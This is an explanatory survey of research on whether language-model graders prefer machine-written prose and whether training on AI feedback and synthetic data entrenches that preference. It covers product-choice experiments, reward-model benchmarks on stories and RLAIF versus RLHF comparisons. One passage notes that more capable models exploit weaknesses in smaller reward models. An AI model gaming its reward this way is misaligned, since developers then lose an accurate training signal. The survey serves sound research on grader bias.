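# Whether training on AI feedback and synthetic data entrenches preference for machine style

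## How machine style could be reinforced in training

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by picking probable tokens one after another. The resulting prose differs statistically from human prose in wording, structure and tone, and these differences are called machine style.

Language models judge text when they recommend products, rank documents and grade other models' answers during training. Given a machine-written text and a comparable human one, they often pick the machine-written text, and more often than people do. This tendency is a preference for machine style, where "preference" refers only to how often models choose such text. Developers now train new models partly on text and grades from older models. This training could cause entrenchment, in which the preference persists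 or grows from one model generation to the next.

### Models choosing between human and machine descriptions

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) measured the preference directly. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products from an e-commerce site, abstracts of 100 scientific papers, and Wikipedia plot summaries of 250 films. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) each wrote their own text for the same items. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features, and the writing model saw only the title and that list. For papers, the model received the full text without its abstract, plus a word limit, because without one the generated abstracts were two to three times longer than the human ones. For films, it received only the title and year.

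The same five models then acted as selectors. They were prompted to make a practical recommendation, such as which of two papers to include in a literature review, without being told who had written each one. Every pair appeared twice, once in each order. For comparison, 13 research assistants, six for each set of items, did the same task blind, but only on texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Machine text shown against the human text | Models chose the machine text | People chose the machine text |
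|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, products | 89% | 36% |
| GPT-4, papers | 78% | 61% |
| GPT-4, films | 70% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5, products | 66% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5, papers | 60% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5, films | 56% | 57% |

The finding rests mainly on the product figures. Żatuchin (2026) recalculated the results from the raw counts in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. In the data behind the first row, the five selectors chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. The gap is 11 to 17 points for papers and films, and it disappears for GPT-3.5's film summaries.

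These results rest on a small human baseline of six people per set, which Laurito and colleagues call preliminary. The film comparison is also less controlled than the other two, because a model working from a title and a year may recall different parts of the plot than a Wikipedia editor included, and a selector could respond to that difference. However, some selectors may well prefer machine text more strongly than the table suggests, because they also favor whichever text comes first. Llama 3.1 chose the first product 73% of the time, and GPT-4 did the same with films. Showing each pair in both orders balances this habit but doesn't remove it. If a selector takes the first text 80% of the time regardless of who wrote it, and the machine text in 90% of the remaining cases, its measured share is only 58%. All five models date from 2023 or 2024, so the results don't cover the models of late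 2026.

Yu (2025) objected to this interpretation in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, arguing that the selectors might be reacting to superficial regularities of style rather than to authorship, and that some of the human texts might be worse, especially if amateurs wrote them. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Yu et al* that professionals typically write product descriptions and abstracts, and that their measure counts as bias only the part of the models' preference that exceeds the human preference. They largely accepted the point about style and were content to call the result a "halo effect", in which a familiar prose style raises the rating of the thing described, but they held that this is still a mistake about the product.

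Yu's reading is the more troubling of the two for training. During training, a grader (any model whose scores or choices are used to train or evaluate another model) mostly compares machine answers with other machine answers. Recognising authorship alone would therefore rarely affect its choices, but a reaction to style could affect every comparison.

### How developers train a model, and where other models come in

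Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer runs trillions of tokens through the model and adjusts its parameters to raise the probability it assigns to each token that came next. Styles that are common in that text become more probable in the model's output.

Much of the training text comes from the web, which now contains a good deal of machine writing. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran automatic detectors over 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and corrected the results for the detectors' error rates. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages held AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

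Counts limited to newer pages are higher. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled websites published between 2022 and 2025 from the Internet Archive. By mid-2025, a detector classified roughly 35% of newly published sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The Pew Research Center also found 35% among pages in a July 2026 crawl with publication dates after ChatGPT's launch.

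These figures don't measure the machine-written share of any developer's training data. They count pages rather than tokens, and they count a page in full even if a person wrote it and a model polished it. Developers also filter what they crawl, and Visokay and colleagues measured the crawl before any such filtering. In August 2026 the machine share was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked, so a filter that favours established sites would lower it. A language model used as a filter might raise it if it favours machine prose. Dolezal and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of stylistic diversity as machine text spread, although they did find less diversity of meaning and more positive sentiment.

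Developers also add machine text on purpose. Synthetic data is training text that a model wrote or rewrote. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model with 400 billion parameters whose data supplier, DatologyAI, generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text. About 6.5 trillion of those tokens were web documents that a model had rephrased, for instance as questions and answers or in a more instructive tone. Arcee trained the model on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a mix of 20 trillion. The synthetic text would make up about 40% of that mix if all of it were included, but the developers give no exact share. Rephrasing matters here because it keeps the content of a human document but replaces the human wording. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, an open pretraining corpus made entirely of synthetic text generated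 from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. The models trained on it are small.

A newly pretrained model continues text plausibly but doesn't answer questions reliably. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate example answers, using the same next-token objective. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes how the company made such examples for a 550-billion-parameter model. For ordinary chat, NVIDIA took opening prompts from public collections of conversations, sampled several answers to each from Z.ai's GLM-5 model, and kept the answer that a reward model scored highest. A language model also wrote the user's later messages.

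A reward model is a model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers to give any answer a numerical score. The usual bridge between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. The developer adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible under the formula. Only the difference between the scores matters, and equal scores give each answer a 50% probability of being chosen.

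The formula can convert the results on GPT-4's product descriptions into rewards if we assume, for simplicity, that every pair has the same score difference. A reward model fitted to the choices of the five selector models, which chose the machine text 89% of the time, would score it about 2.1 points above the human text. A reward model fitted to the choices of the research assistants, who chose the machine text 36% of the time, would score it about 0.6 points below. In this case, replacing the human raters with models would flip the sign of this difference.

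Reinforcement learning puts the scores to use. The model in training writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and with that penalty the ideal end point has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The starting model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_0$, the trained model gives it with probability $\pi^*$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Because the grader's score is in the exponent, small differences in score can produce large differences in probability. If two answers are equally good and equally probable at the start, but the grader scores one half a point higher because of its style, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the odds in favour of that answer at the ideal end point are $e^5$,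 or about 148 to 1. Actual training runs stop well before that point, but the arithmetic explains how a grader's mild preference for a style can become a fixed habit in the trained model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches a similar goal without a separate reward model. It trains directly on pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, minimising

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

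where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The log-ratio of the new model to the old one stands in for the score. Any feature that preferred answers have more often than rejected ones, style included, tends to become more probable.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) points out that almost all current pipelines include such a preference stage, and that earlier models either write the candidate answers or rank and select them. When a model instead of a person produces the preference labels or scores, they are called AI feedback, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback is abbreviated RLAIF. The feedback may come from a reward model or from an LLM judge, a general language model that the developer prompts to score or compare texts.

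NVIDIA's grader for chat falls between those two types. It is a language model that writes out its reasoning about two answers before scoring them, and NVIDIA built it from Nemotron 3 Ultra as it stood after SFT. NVIDIA's reason was that more capable models are better at exploiting the weaknesses of a smaller reward model, so the grader has to grow too. As a result, a model that had learned to imitate GLM-5's chat answers then graded chat answers from a closely related model. Several rounds of reinforcement learning against this grader produced a specialised "chat teacher", and further training then moved the main model towards that teacher and others like it.

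How much training can reinforce machine style depends on the task. In mathematics and programming, the reward often comes from a reference answer or a set of tests, so style has little effect on it. Machine style can earn reward mainly in open-ended prose, where the reward depends entirely on a grader's opinion.

### Writing in machine style and preferring it

Producing machine style is different from preferring it, and much of the evidence concerns only one of them. A conventional reward model outputs only a score, so it can prefer machine style without producing any. A developer could also train a model to write plain, human-sounding prose without changing how it behaves as a judge. Even in the experiment on products, a model could choose machine text more often than its own text was chosen. On average, the selectors took GPT-3.5's product descriptions 66% of the time, yet GPT-3.5 as a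 selector took GPT-4's at least 77% of the time. Żatuchin's re-analysis of the same data detected no extra preference by models for their own text.

A possible connection between the two runs through perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a given model. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

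so a text whose every token the model expected has a perplexity near 1. Pretraining and SFT are procedures for lowering perplexity on the training text. A model trained on a great deal of machine prose will therefore find machine prose predictable, including prose that other models wrote. One of the detectors that Visokay and colleagues used on English pages works from a ratio of perplexities, which would be useless if machine and human text were equally surprising to a model.

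If a model's judgments favor text it can easily predict, the training that gives it a style would also give it a preference for that style, without anyone intending either. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues in which model judges gave higher scores to low-perplexity text, regardless of who wrote it. Experiments on search models test this explanation more directly.

An AI judge does not inevitably favor text with low perplexity. It reads two texts and outputs a verdict, and no code feeds either text's perplexity into that verdict. The relation between perplexity and verdict also can't be as simple as "lower is better". As Roe and colleagues note, text that has collapsed into repetition can have very low perplexity, and a competent judge should mark it down.

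Training rewarded predictability by design in one case, the stage that moved Nemotron 3 Ultra towards its teachers. The main model wrote an answer, and the training signal for each token was the log-probability that the teacher gave it minus the log-probability that the main model gave it. Leaving aside the second term, an answer scores higher when the teacher gives it a higher probability. This passes on a way of writing very efficiently, but the training signal alone does not establish whether it also passes on a way of judging.

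### The loop as a series of testable links

Entrenchment requires four conditions, each of which can fail while the others hold. First, graders must favour machine prose over comparable human prose. Second, training on their grades must move the writing model further towards machine style. Third, that model's text or judgments must be used to train a successor. Fourth, when the successor acts as a grader, it must favour machine prose at least as strongly as its predecessor did.

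The study by Laurito and colleagues is only indirect evidence on the claim about graders, because it tested general assistants choosing products, papers and films, and a developer's reward model may behave differently. A proper test would give actual graders pairs of texts that match in content and quality but differ in whether a person or a model wrote them. It would also include enough human judges to estimate how much of the preference people share.

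In NVIDIA's chat data every candidate answer came from GLM-5, so the reward model had no human answers to score. In such a setting, a grader's strong preference for machine text over human text has no effect unless the grader also ranks the more machine-like of two machine answers higher. That is plausible if the preference is for style, as Yu suggested, but it needs to be measured separately. The cleanest experiment would train copies of one model against different graders, keep everything else equal, and compare how the copies write.

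The passing of text and judgments from one model to another is the best documented of the four, since developers describe it in their own technical reports. It also happens between companies. NVIDIA's fine-tuning data include answers and reasoning from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Qwen and OpenAI models as well as GLM-5, so the "previous generation" of a model is often another company's product. Using several sources might dilute the quirks of any one of them, but it would do less to dilute a style they all share.

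The remaining factor, the successor's own preference, is the hardest to measure, and the term "entrenchment" depends on it. A successor may write in a heavier machine style than its predecessor without favoring that style more when it chooses between texts. To test for a change in preference, an experimenter has to give both generations the same pairs of human and machine texts. If each generation instead judged new text from the latest model, the share of machine texts chosen could rise simply because the newer model writes better product descriptions.

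## Reward models that score machine-written stories above human ones

Fiction is a good test of whether graders favour machine prose, because the reward for a story depends on a grader's opinion and public archives hold many stories that people wrote before chatbots existed. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used such stories to test reward models, whereas Laurito and colleagues had tested general assistants.

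### How the StoryRMB benchmark works

The StoryRMB benchmark has 1,133 items. Each item is a short premise with four stories based on it, one of them labelled "best". A reward model scores each story separately and passes the item if it gives the labelled story the highest score. Random scoring would pass 25% of the items.

In 624 of the items, all four stories are machine-written, one each by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen-Long and a Grok model. The other 509 items take their premises from WritingPrompts, a collection of prompts and stories from a Reddit forum, and compare the original human story with three machine stories. The instructions for those machine stories were to write like a thoughtful novelist and avoid mechanical repetition, so the stories were already written to avoid the most obvious machine style.

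The two groups got their labels in different ways. For the machine-only items, four other language models (GLM-4.5, Qwen2.5-Max, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1) scored and ranked the stories. The team then measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the number of story pairs two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four stories make six pairs, so two rankings that differ on one pair have a tau of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. In the 230 items where the average tau was below 0.6, people ranked the stories. In the other 394, annotators checked the models' combined ranking, which stood if they couldn't decide.

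For items with a human story, the team presumed that story was the best of the four. They removed stories under 100 words, then asked annotators only to verify that presumption. They began with 600 items and dropped the 91 that annotators marked "unsure".

### Scores below chance

| Grader | Type | Items passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 66.3% |
| Grok-3 | LLM judge | 62.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 56.8% |
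| Qwen3-8B | LLM judge | 53.5% |
| ArmoRM (8B) | reward model | 49.7% |
| Skywork-Reward (27B) | reward model | 32.7% |
| GRM (8B) | reward model | 31.1% |
| Skywork-Reward (8B) | reward model | 31.0% |
| *Random scoring* | | *25%* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LLM judge | 24.3% |
| WQRM | reward model | 24.0% |
| InternLM2-Reward (20B) | reward model | 21.3% |
| InternLM2-Reward (7B) | reward model | 18.7% |
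| QRM (8B) | reward model | 14.9% |

A grader that picked at random would score about 25%. With 1,133 items, chance alone can move the score by a point or two, so WQRM and Llama 3.1 may be guessing. QRM scores ten points below chance, so it must be responding to a real feature of the stories but judging it in the wrong direction.

QRM's results suggest a very strong preference for machine-written stories. It passed about 169 items in total. If it passed the machine-only items at the chance rate, 156 of 624, it picked the human story in only about 13 of the other 509. The alternative is much less plausible. If QRM picked the human story at the chance rate, about 127 times in 509, it passed only 42 of the machine-only items, or 7%, and it's hard to think of a reason why.

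Xia and colleagues compared the two groups of items directly for some of the other graders and found that existing models did significantly worse when the best story was human. They plot those results as bars without printing the values. They give figures for both groups only for a different grader, a published method of prompting a language model to score stories, which passed 94% of the machine-only items and 54% of the items with a human story.

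That 40-point drop is weaker evidence than QRM's total. The scorer still put the human story above all three machine stories in 54% of those items, more than twice the chance rate, so it doesn't favour machine stories in any simple sense, though it favours human stories less often than the labels do. The 94% also overstates the scorer's accuracy, because scores from prompted language models supplied the draft labels for most of the machine-only items, and a similar method would be expected to agree with them.

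Some of the poor results may come from reward models' inability to judge creative writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), by a team from ByteDance Seed and M-A-P, provides a useful control because its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, consists entirely of machine-written text, with 1,800 pairs of pieces in English and Chinese. The team first removed pieces with factual or serious grammatical errors, and trained annotators then rated the rest for creative quality. The benchmark includes a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better piece and the scores differed by at least one point on a four-point scale.

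Conventional reward models averaged 52.7% and LLM judges 53.9%, where chance is 50%. Two quite different reward models have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error, so the 52.7% average may be slightly off. One reward model that writes out its reasoning before deciding reached 81.8% in English, but two others of the same type got 56.8% and 62.5%, so writing out the reasoning wasn't enough by itself.

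So many graders are close to guessing about creative quality even when they can't use machine style to tell a human text from a machine one. That could explain much of the gap between 31% and a good score on StoryRMB, but not a score of 15%, which is worse than guessing. A total near 25% doesn't rule out a preference for machine style either, because a decent score on the machine-only items can offset a very low one on the human items.

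The pattern predates StoryRMB. In 2024, Lee, Tack and Shin reported in *ReMoDetect* that reward models gave higher scores to text from aligned language models, meaning models already trained towards human preferences, than to human text. They used the difference to detect machine writing. The difference may be partly because developers train aligned models to produce whatever reward models score highly, while human authors have no such training. A reward model could therefore score machine text higher even if it had not favoured such text before that training began.

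### Whether the human stories are better

StoryRMB counts a grader as wrong whenever it doesn't choose the human story. This is fair only if the human stories are better, and the labelling procedure gives some reason for doubt. Annotators were asked whether the human story was the best of the four, rather than to rank the stories blind, and the question gave away the expected answer. Xia and colleagues give only one reason for dropping an item at that stage, which is an "unsure" mark. If there was no other reason, annotators never decided that a machine story was better in 600 attempts.

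Blind ratings of stories from the same collection look quite different. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) took 100 human stories from WritingPrompts and 100 stories by five language models. People and an LLM judge rated them from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, with no information about who had written what. Five of the eleven show the pattern:

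| Quality | People: human stories | People: machine stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

People rated the human and machine stories about equally. The only statistically significant differences, in authenticity and elaboration, favoured the machine stories. The judge scored the machine stories significantly higher on all eleven qualities.

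The size of the judge's preference is harder to interpret. On creativity, its gap is 0.10 points, almost the same as the gap of 0.11 in human ratings, and it is statistically significant mainly because the judge's scores hardly vary. On novelty, fluency and authenticity, the judge's gap is clearly larger than the human one. The judge also gave every machine story a perfect 5 on six qualities, including fluency, originality and creativity, so a human story could tie with a machine story on those qualities but not beat it.

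Because of this ceiling, if a developer used this judge's creativity scores as a reward, every machine-written candidate would earn the same 5, and training would have no basis for favoring one over another. The scores would strongly penalize human prose but would not reward the model for becoming more machine-like. A finer scale or head-to-head comparisons might reveal differences among the machine-written candidates.

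Tutone and colleagues also calculated each story's perplexity under the judge model. Stories with lower perplexity scored higher on all eleven qualities, even originality and novelty. This fits the idea that models give higher scores to text they can easily predict, but machine stories tend to be more predictable anyway, so the effect of predictability is hard to separate from that of authorship. Human ratings of effectiveness also tended to be higher for stories with lower perplexity, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

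These ratings make the better graders' "errors" on human stories in StoryRMB doubtful evidence of bias. If typical readers find WritingPrompts stories and machine stories about equally good, an unbiased grader choosing among four stories would pick the human one roughly a quarter of the time, and passing it over would not be a mistake in most items. QRM's results are stronger evidence of bias, because it picked the human story in about 3% of items, far less often than a grader that considered all four stories equal would. The comparison is only approximate, because the machine stories in the two studies came from different sets of models and prompts.

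### Retraining a grader on human stories

Xia and colleagues also tried to repair the problem. They trained two graders, both called StoryReward, on nearly 94,000 pairs of stories. One started from Llama 3.1 8B and the other from Qwen3-8B. The pairs came from four sources:

| Number of pairs | Preferred story | Rejected story |
|---|---|---|
| about 6,000 | human story with more readers | human story with fewer readers |
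| about 30,000 | human story | a model's rewrite of the same story |
| about 10,000 | machine story whose writer saw the human continuation | machine story whose writer did not |
| the rest, about 48,000 | machine story that a model judged better, or that a larger model wrote | another machine story |

The rewrites are the most interesting group for machine style. Some prompts asked the model to damage the story, for example by changing its ending. Others asked for apparent improvements, such as a more "evocative, poetic, and rhythmical" version or one with more of the characters' inner conflicts. The training data count both kinds as worse. A grader trained on such pairs learns to mark down some of the flourishes that a language model adds when asked to write well.

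The Qwen version scored 75.0% on StoryRMB, compared with 53.5% for Qwen3-8B as an ordinary judge, and the Llama version improved from 24.3% to 61.4%. Both models are small, yet the Qwen version beat GPT-4o. It did especially well on items with human stories but lagged behind some other graders on those with only machine-written stories.

The team first trained a reward model with the original human stories as the preferred answers and machine stories as the rejected ones. It did much worse, passing less than 30% of StoryRMB. Their explanation is that human and machine stories differ so much on the surface that the model could tell them apart without learning anything about quality.

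This can't be the whole explanation. A grader that had learned only to choose human stories would have passed all 509 human items, or 45% of the benchmark, plus any others it guessed correctly. The failed grader scored below 45%. It seems to have learned a shortcut specific to its training stories, perhaps based on their source or length, that didn't help it recognise the human stories in StoryRMB. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to fix a grader by training it with human text as the right answer and machine text as the wrong one.

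It is also unclear how much of StoryReward's success comes from human writing. The team replaced each of the three human-based groups in turn with the same number of machine-only pairs, in which the larger model's story was marked as preferred. Accuracy for the Qwen version fell from 75.0% to 73.9% without the pairs of human stories, to 72.8% without the guided continuations, and to 69.9% without the rewrites. Even the lowest of these is 16 points above the untrained judge. The team didn't report a version with all three groups replaced, which would show whether the human material was necessary.

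There is also little evidence that the training pairs are labeled correctly. The rewriting method assumes that human stories are better than the rewrites, and the team checked this on 20 samples. Even if all 20 had agreed with the assumption, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Among 30,000 pairs, that would be about 4,000 with reversed labels. Reward models can tolerate some reversed labels, but a sample of 20 is too small to give a good estimate of how many there were.

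StoryReward may also have picked up surface features of human prose. Xia and colleagues measured the kurtosis of sentence lengths, a statistic that rises when a few sentences are much longer or shorter than the others, as often happens in human writing. The stories that StoryReward-Qwen chose had a kurtosis about 12% higher than the stories labelled best, and the excess was slightly larger when it chose wrongly. They suggest that it may treat uneven sentence lengths as a sign of quality. ArmoRM, the best of the older reward models, chose stories with a kurtosis 24% lower. A model trained against StoryReward might develop a new set of mannerisms.

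Another test avoids some of these doubts. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and people ranked them. StoryReward and another reward model each selected the best story from the same 16. StoryReward usually selected the one that people had ranked higher, and Xia and colleagues report that it selected the worse one in fewer than 30% of cases. Every story was machine-written, so a preference for human prose couldn't have helped, and the training did teach StoryReward something about quality. It is less certain how far the training also removed a preference for machine style, because the human stories in both the training data and StoryRMB come partly from WritingPrompts. A test with human fiction from another source would help to settle this.

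### Preferences among machine styles

Because graders in training mostly compare machine answers, their preferences among machine styles matter more there than their opinion of human stories.

*RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), has some evidence on this in an appendix. Developers normally build a reward model by training an existing language model further to output scores. Malik and colleagues took reward models built from three families (Tulu, Llama and Qwen) and had them rank answers by eight language models to 977 prompts. Raw scores aren't comparable across reward models, so they compared ranks, asking, for example, whether Qwen-based reward models ranked Qwen's answers higher than other reward models did. This controls for differences in answer quality, since every reward model ranked the same answers.

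Reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or its family, slightly higher. This preference was statistically significant, and it remained when the team separated the reward models by the preference data used to train them. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which include answers from a Tulu model, favoured Tulu more strongly. A reward model's preferences can therefore come from both its base model and its training data.

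Even a small bias in a grader towards its own model family's writing could matter more than its size suggests, because developers have a practical reason to choose a grader from the same family as the model they are training. In the same work, Malik and colleagues trained a Tulu model by reinforcement learning against various reward models. Its average score on nine tasks started at 54.1. It rose to about 60 with reasonably good Tulu-based reward models and matching training prompts, but to no more than 56.4 with Llama-based reward models, even though those scored better on the reward-model benchmark. The experiment doesn't show that style caused the difference, but it does mean that developers who want the best results will often use a grader that favours the model's own way of writing.

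Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured sensitivity to style more finely. For each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, they calculated how probable the answer was under a language model $m$, per byte of text so that models with different tokens could be compared. They then subtracted the median of the same figure across the other language models in a panel of ten:

$$\Delta s_m = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)} - \operatorname*{median}_{p \neq m} \frac{\log P_p(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}$$

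A high value means that the answer is more natural for model $m$ than for the other models, so it is roughly in $m$'s own style. The team calculated these values for 4,800 answers, which 24 language models had written to real users' prompts, and correlated them with the scores from five reward models.

The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value. Squaring that gives about 1% of the variance in how the rewards ranked the answers. For individual language models the correlations reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4% to 16% of the variance. Their sign varied, so reward models penalised some dialects and rewarded others. Newer reward models were about as sensitive as one from 2023.

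### Why a large gap and a small correlation can both be true

The 1% effect that Fein and colleagues found is mostly compatible with a reward model that may pick the human story only 3% of the time, because their measure subtracts the median score across ten language models. If a piece of generic assistant prose is highly predictable to all ten, the median is high too, and $\Delta s_m$ is near zero. The measure therefore captures differences between Llama's prose and Qwen's or Gemma's, but removes much of what those models have in common, which would most plausibly set machine stories apart from human ones.

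The choice of texts has a similar effect. If a reward model added two points to any answer in ordinary machine style, a study using only machine-written answers wouldn't detect the bonus, because every answer would get it and the ranking wouldn't change. If one of the answers were a human story, the bonus might decide the result. StoryRMB includes that comparison in 509 items, while Fein and colleagues used only machine-written answers.

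It is also hard to tell from a share of variance how strong a preference is. Suppose half of a set of texts have some stylistic feature, the two halves are equally good, and scores in each half follow a bell curve of the same width. If the feature explains 1% of the variance in scores, a text with it will beat a text without it about 56% of the time. If it explains 16%, that rises to about 73%. The effect is larger when there are several rivals. A story without the feature, facing three that have it, would come first 20% of the time in the 1% case and 8% of the time in the 16% case, compared with 25% for an unbiased grader. So the upper end of what Fein and colleagues found would produce results as lopsided as some of those in StoryRMB, if it applied to the difference between human and machine prose.

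One study used fiction, while the other used answers to everyday requests, where accuracy and helpfulness have more influence on the score. The studies also used different reward models, and results within StoryRMB alone ranged from 49.7% for ArmoRM to 14.9% for QRM, so no single number describes how much reward models favour machine style.

The smaller measurement is closer to what happens in training, because it compares only machine-written answers. It still isn't quite the right measure of entrenchment, because subtracting the median removes most of the machine style that models share, and rewarding that shared style could strengthen it.

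## What changes when AI graders replace human raters

If AI graders reward the style that language models share, returning to human raters would help only if people reward it less. People labelled the preference data for the first systems of this kind, so the style may have started with their preferences. In that case, AI feedback would make the problem worse only where AI graders favour machine style more strongly than people do, or favour different parts of it.

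### The same training with human and AI labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and RLAIF can be identical apart from who labels the pairs. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared the two at Google, in work they first released in 2023. They used existing datasets in which human annotators had already chosen between two summaries of a Reddit post, or between two replies from an assistant. To get AI labels for the same pairs of summaries and train on them, they followed these steps:

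1. They gave PaLM 2 Large, a general language model, rating instructions, the post and the two summaries, and asked it to explain which was better.
2. They added that explanation to the prompt and read off the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as the next token. The result was a soft label such as 0.6 and 0.4.
3. They repeated this with the summaries in the opposite order and averaged the two labels, because the model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs.
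4. They trained a reward model, starting from the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small, to reproduce the soft labels.
5. They trained another Extra-Small model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point.

The RLHF training skipped the first three steps and used the annotators' choices. People then compared the two resulting models with each other and with the SFT model both had started from.

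| Judged by people | Summaries | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 52% |

The differences between RLAIF and RLHF in this table could be due to chance. RLAIF did better on a third task, avoiding harmful replies, where people rated 88% of its replies harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF.

Training on AI labels and training on human labels lengthened the summaries by almost the same amount. They averaged 132 characters before either, 164 after RLAIF and 161 after RLHF. When Lee and colleagues estimated the results for summaries of equal length, the win rates over SFT fell to 59% for RLAIF and 61% for RLHF. So about half of each method's apparent advantage came with the extra length.

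They also read the summaries for other differences. The RLHF model sometimes invented plausible details, such as an age for the poster. The RLAIF model sometimes wrote run-on sentences, and several of its summaries ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post hadn't asked that. That ending looks like a learned mannerism, but people who rated 70 examples blind found no significant difference between the two models in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

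This is close to the experiment needed to test the loop, with copies of one model trained against different graders. Its result is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about the graders of 2026. The grader, PaLM 2, had learned to follow instructions but hadn't been through reinforcement learning, the stage most likely to strengthen a preference for machine style. A summary of 160 characters also leaves little room for style, and nobody counted words or constructions. AI judgment influenced even the RLHF model, because the team used a language model's verdicts, along with their own reading, to pick the final version of each model.

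In another variant, the team dropped the reward model and had a language model score each reply from 1 to 10 during training. When the goal was helpful replies, the scoring model was the same checkpoint (saved version) that training started from. People preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time, so a model can learn from its own judgments without a stronger model's help.

### Feedback compared with imitation

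Developers who use a strong model as a grader could instead have it write example answers. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a model's feedback adds anything that its examples wouldn't in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They trained several open models on prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

In the usual recipe, a model first imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the other 90%, GPT-4 chose between an answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the model in training, and DPO trained the model on those choices. Most models did much better after this than after only imitating GPT-3.5, with win rates rising by more than 10 percentage points in some cases. But models that imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts did as well or better. When GPT-4 wrote the examples and also gave the feedback,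 the feedback added little or nothing. The same was true with Claude in GPT-4's place.

Much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback had therefore come from pairing a weak model that wrote the examples with a strong one that graded answers. But GPT-4 both gave the feedback and judged the final test, which compared each trained model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rates measure GPT-4's approval, which may have depended partly on how closely the answers resembled its own.

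If so, dropping AI feedback wouldn't be enough to stop machine style from spreading. GPT-4 rated a model trained to copy its text at least as highly as one trained on its judgments. Developers who want to measure a grader's effect also have to hold the example answers constant, as Lee and colleagues did.

Sharma and colleagues used a toy problem to explain why feedback can be weaker than imitation. There are 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The teacher model's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student model's around the 40th. Feedback on the student's answers improves them, but it can't reward good answers that the student never produces. Similarly, a grader can make a stylistic habit more common only if the habit appears in the answers it grades.

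### The case that people started it

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human annotators systematically favour familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what they have met before and to trust what is easy to read. The team calls the resulting preference typicality bias, and writes a rater's reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

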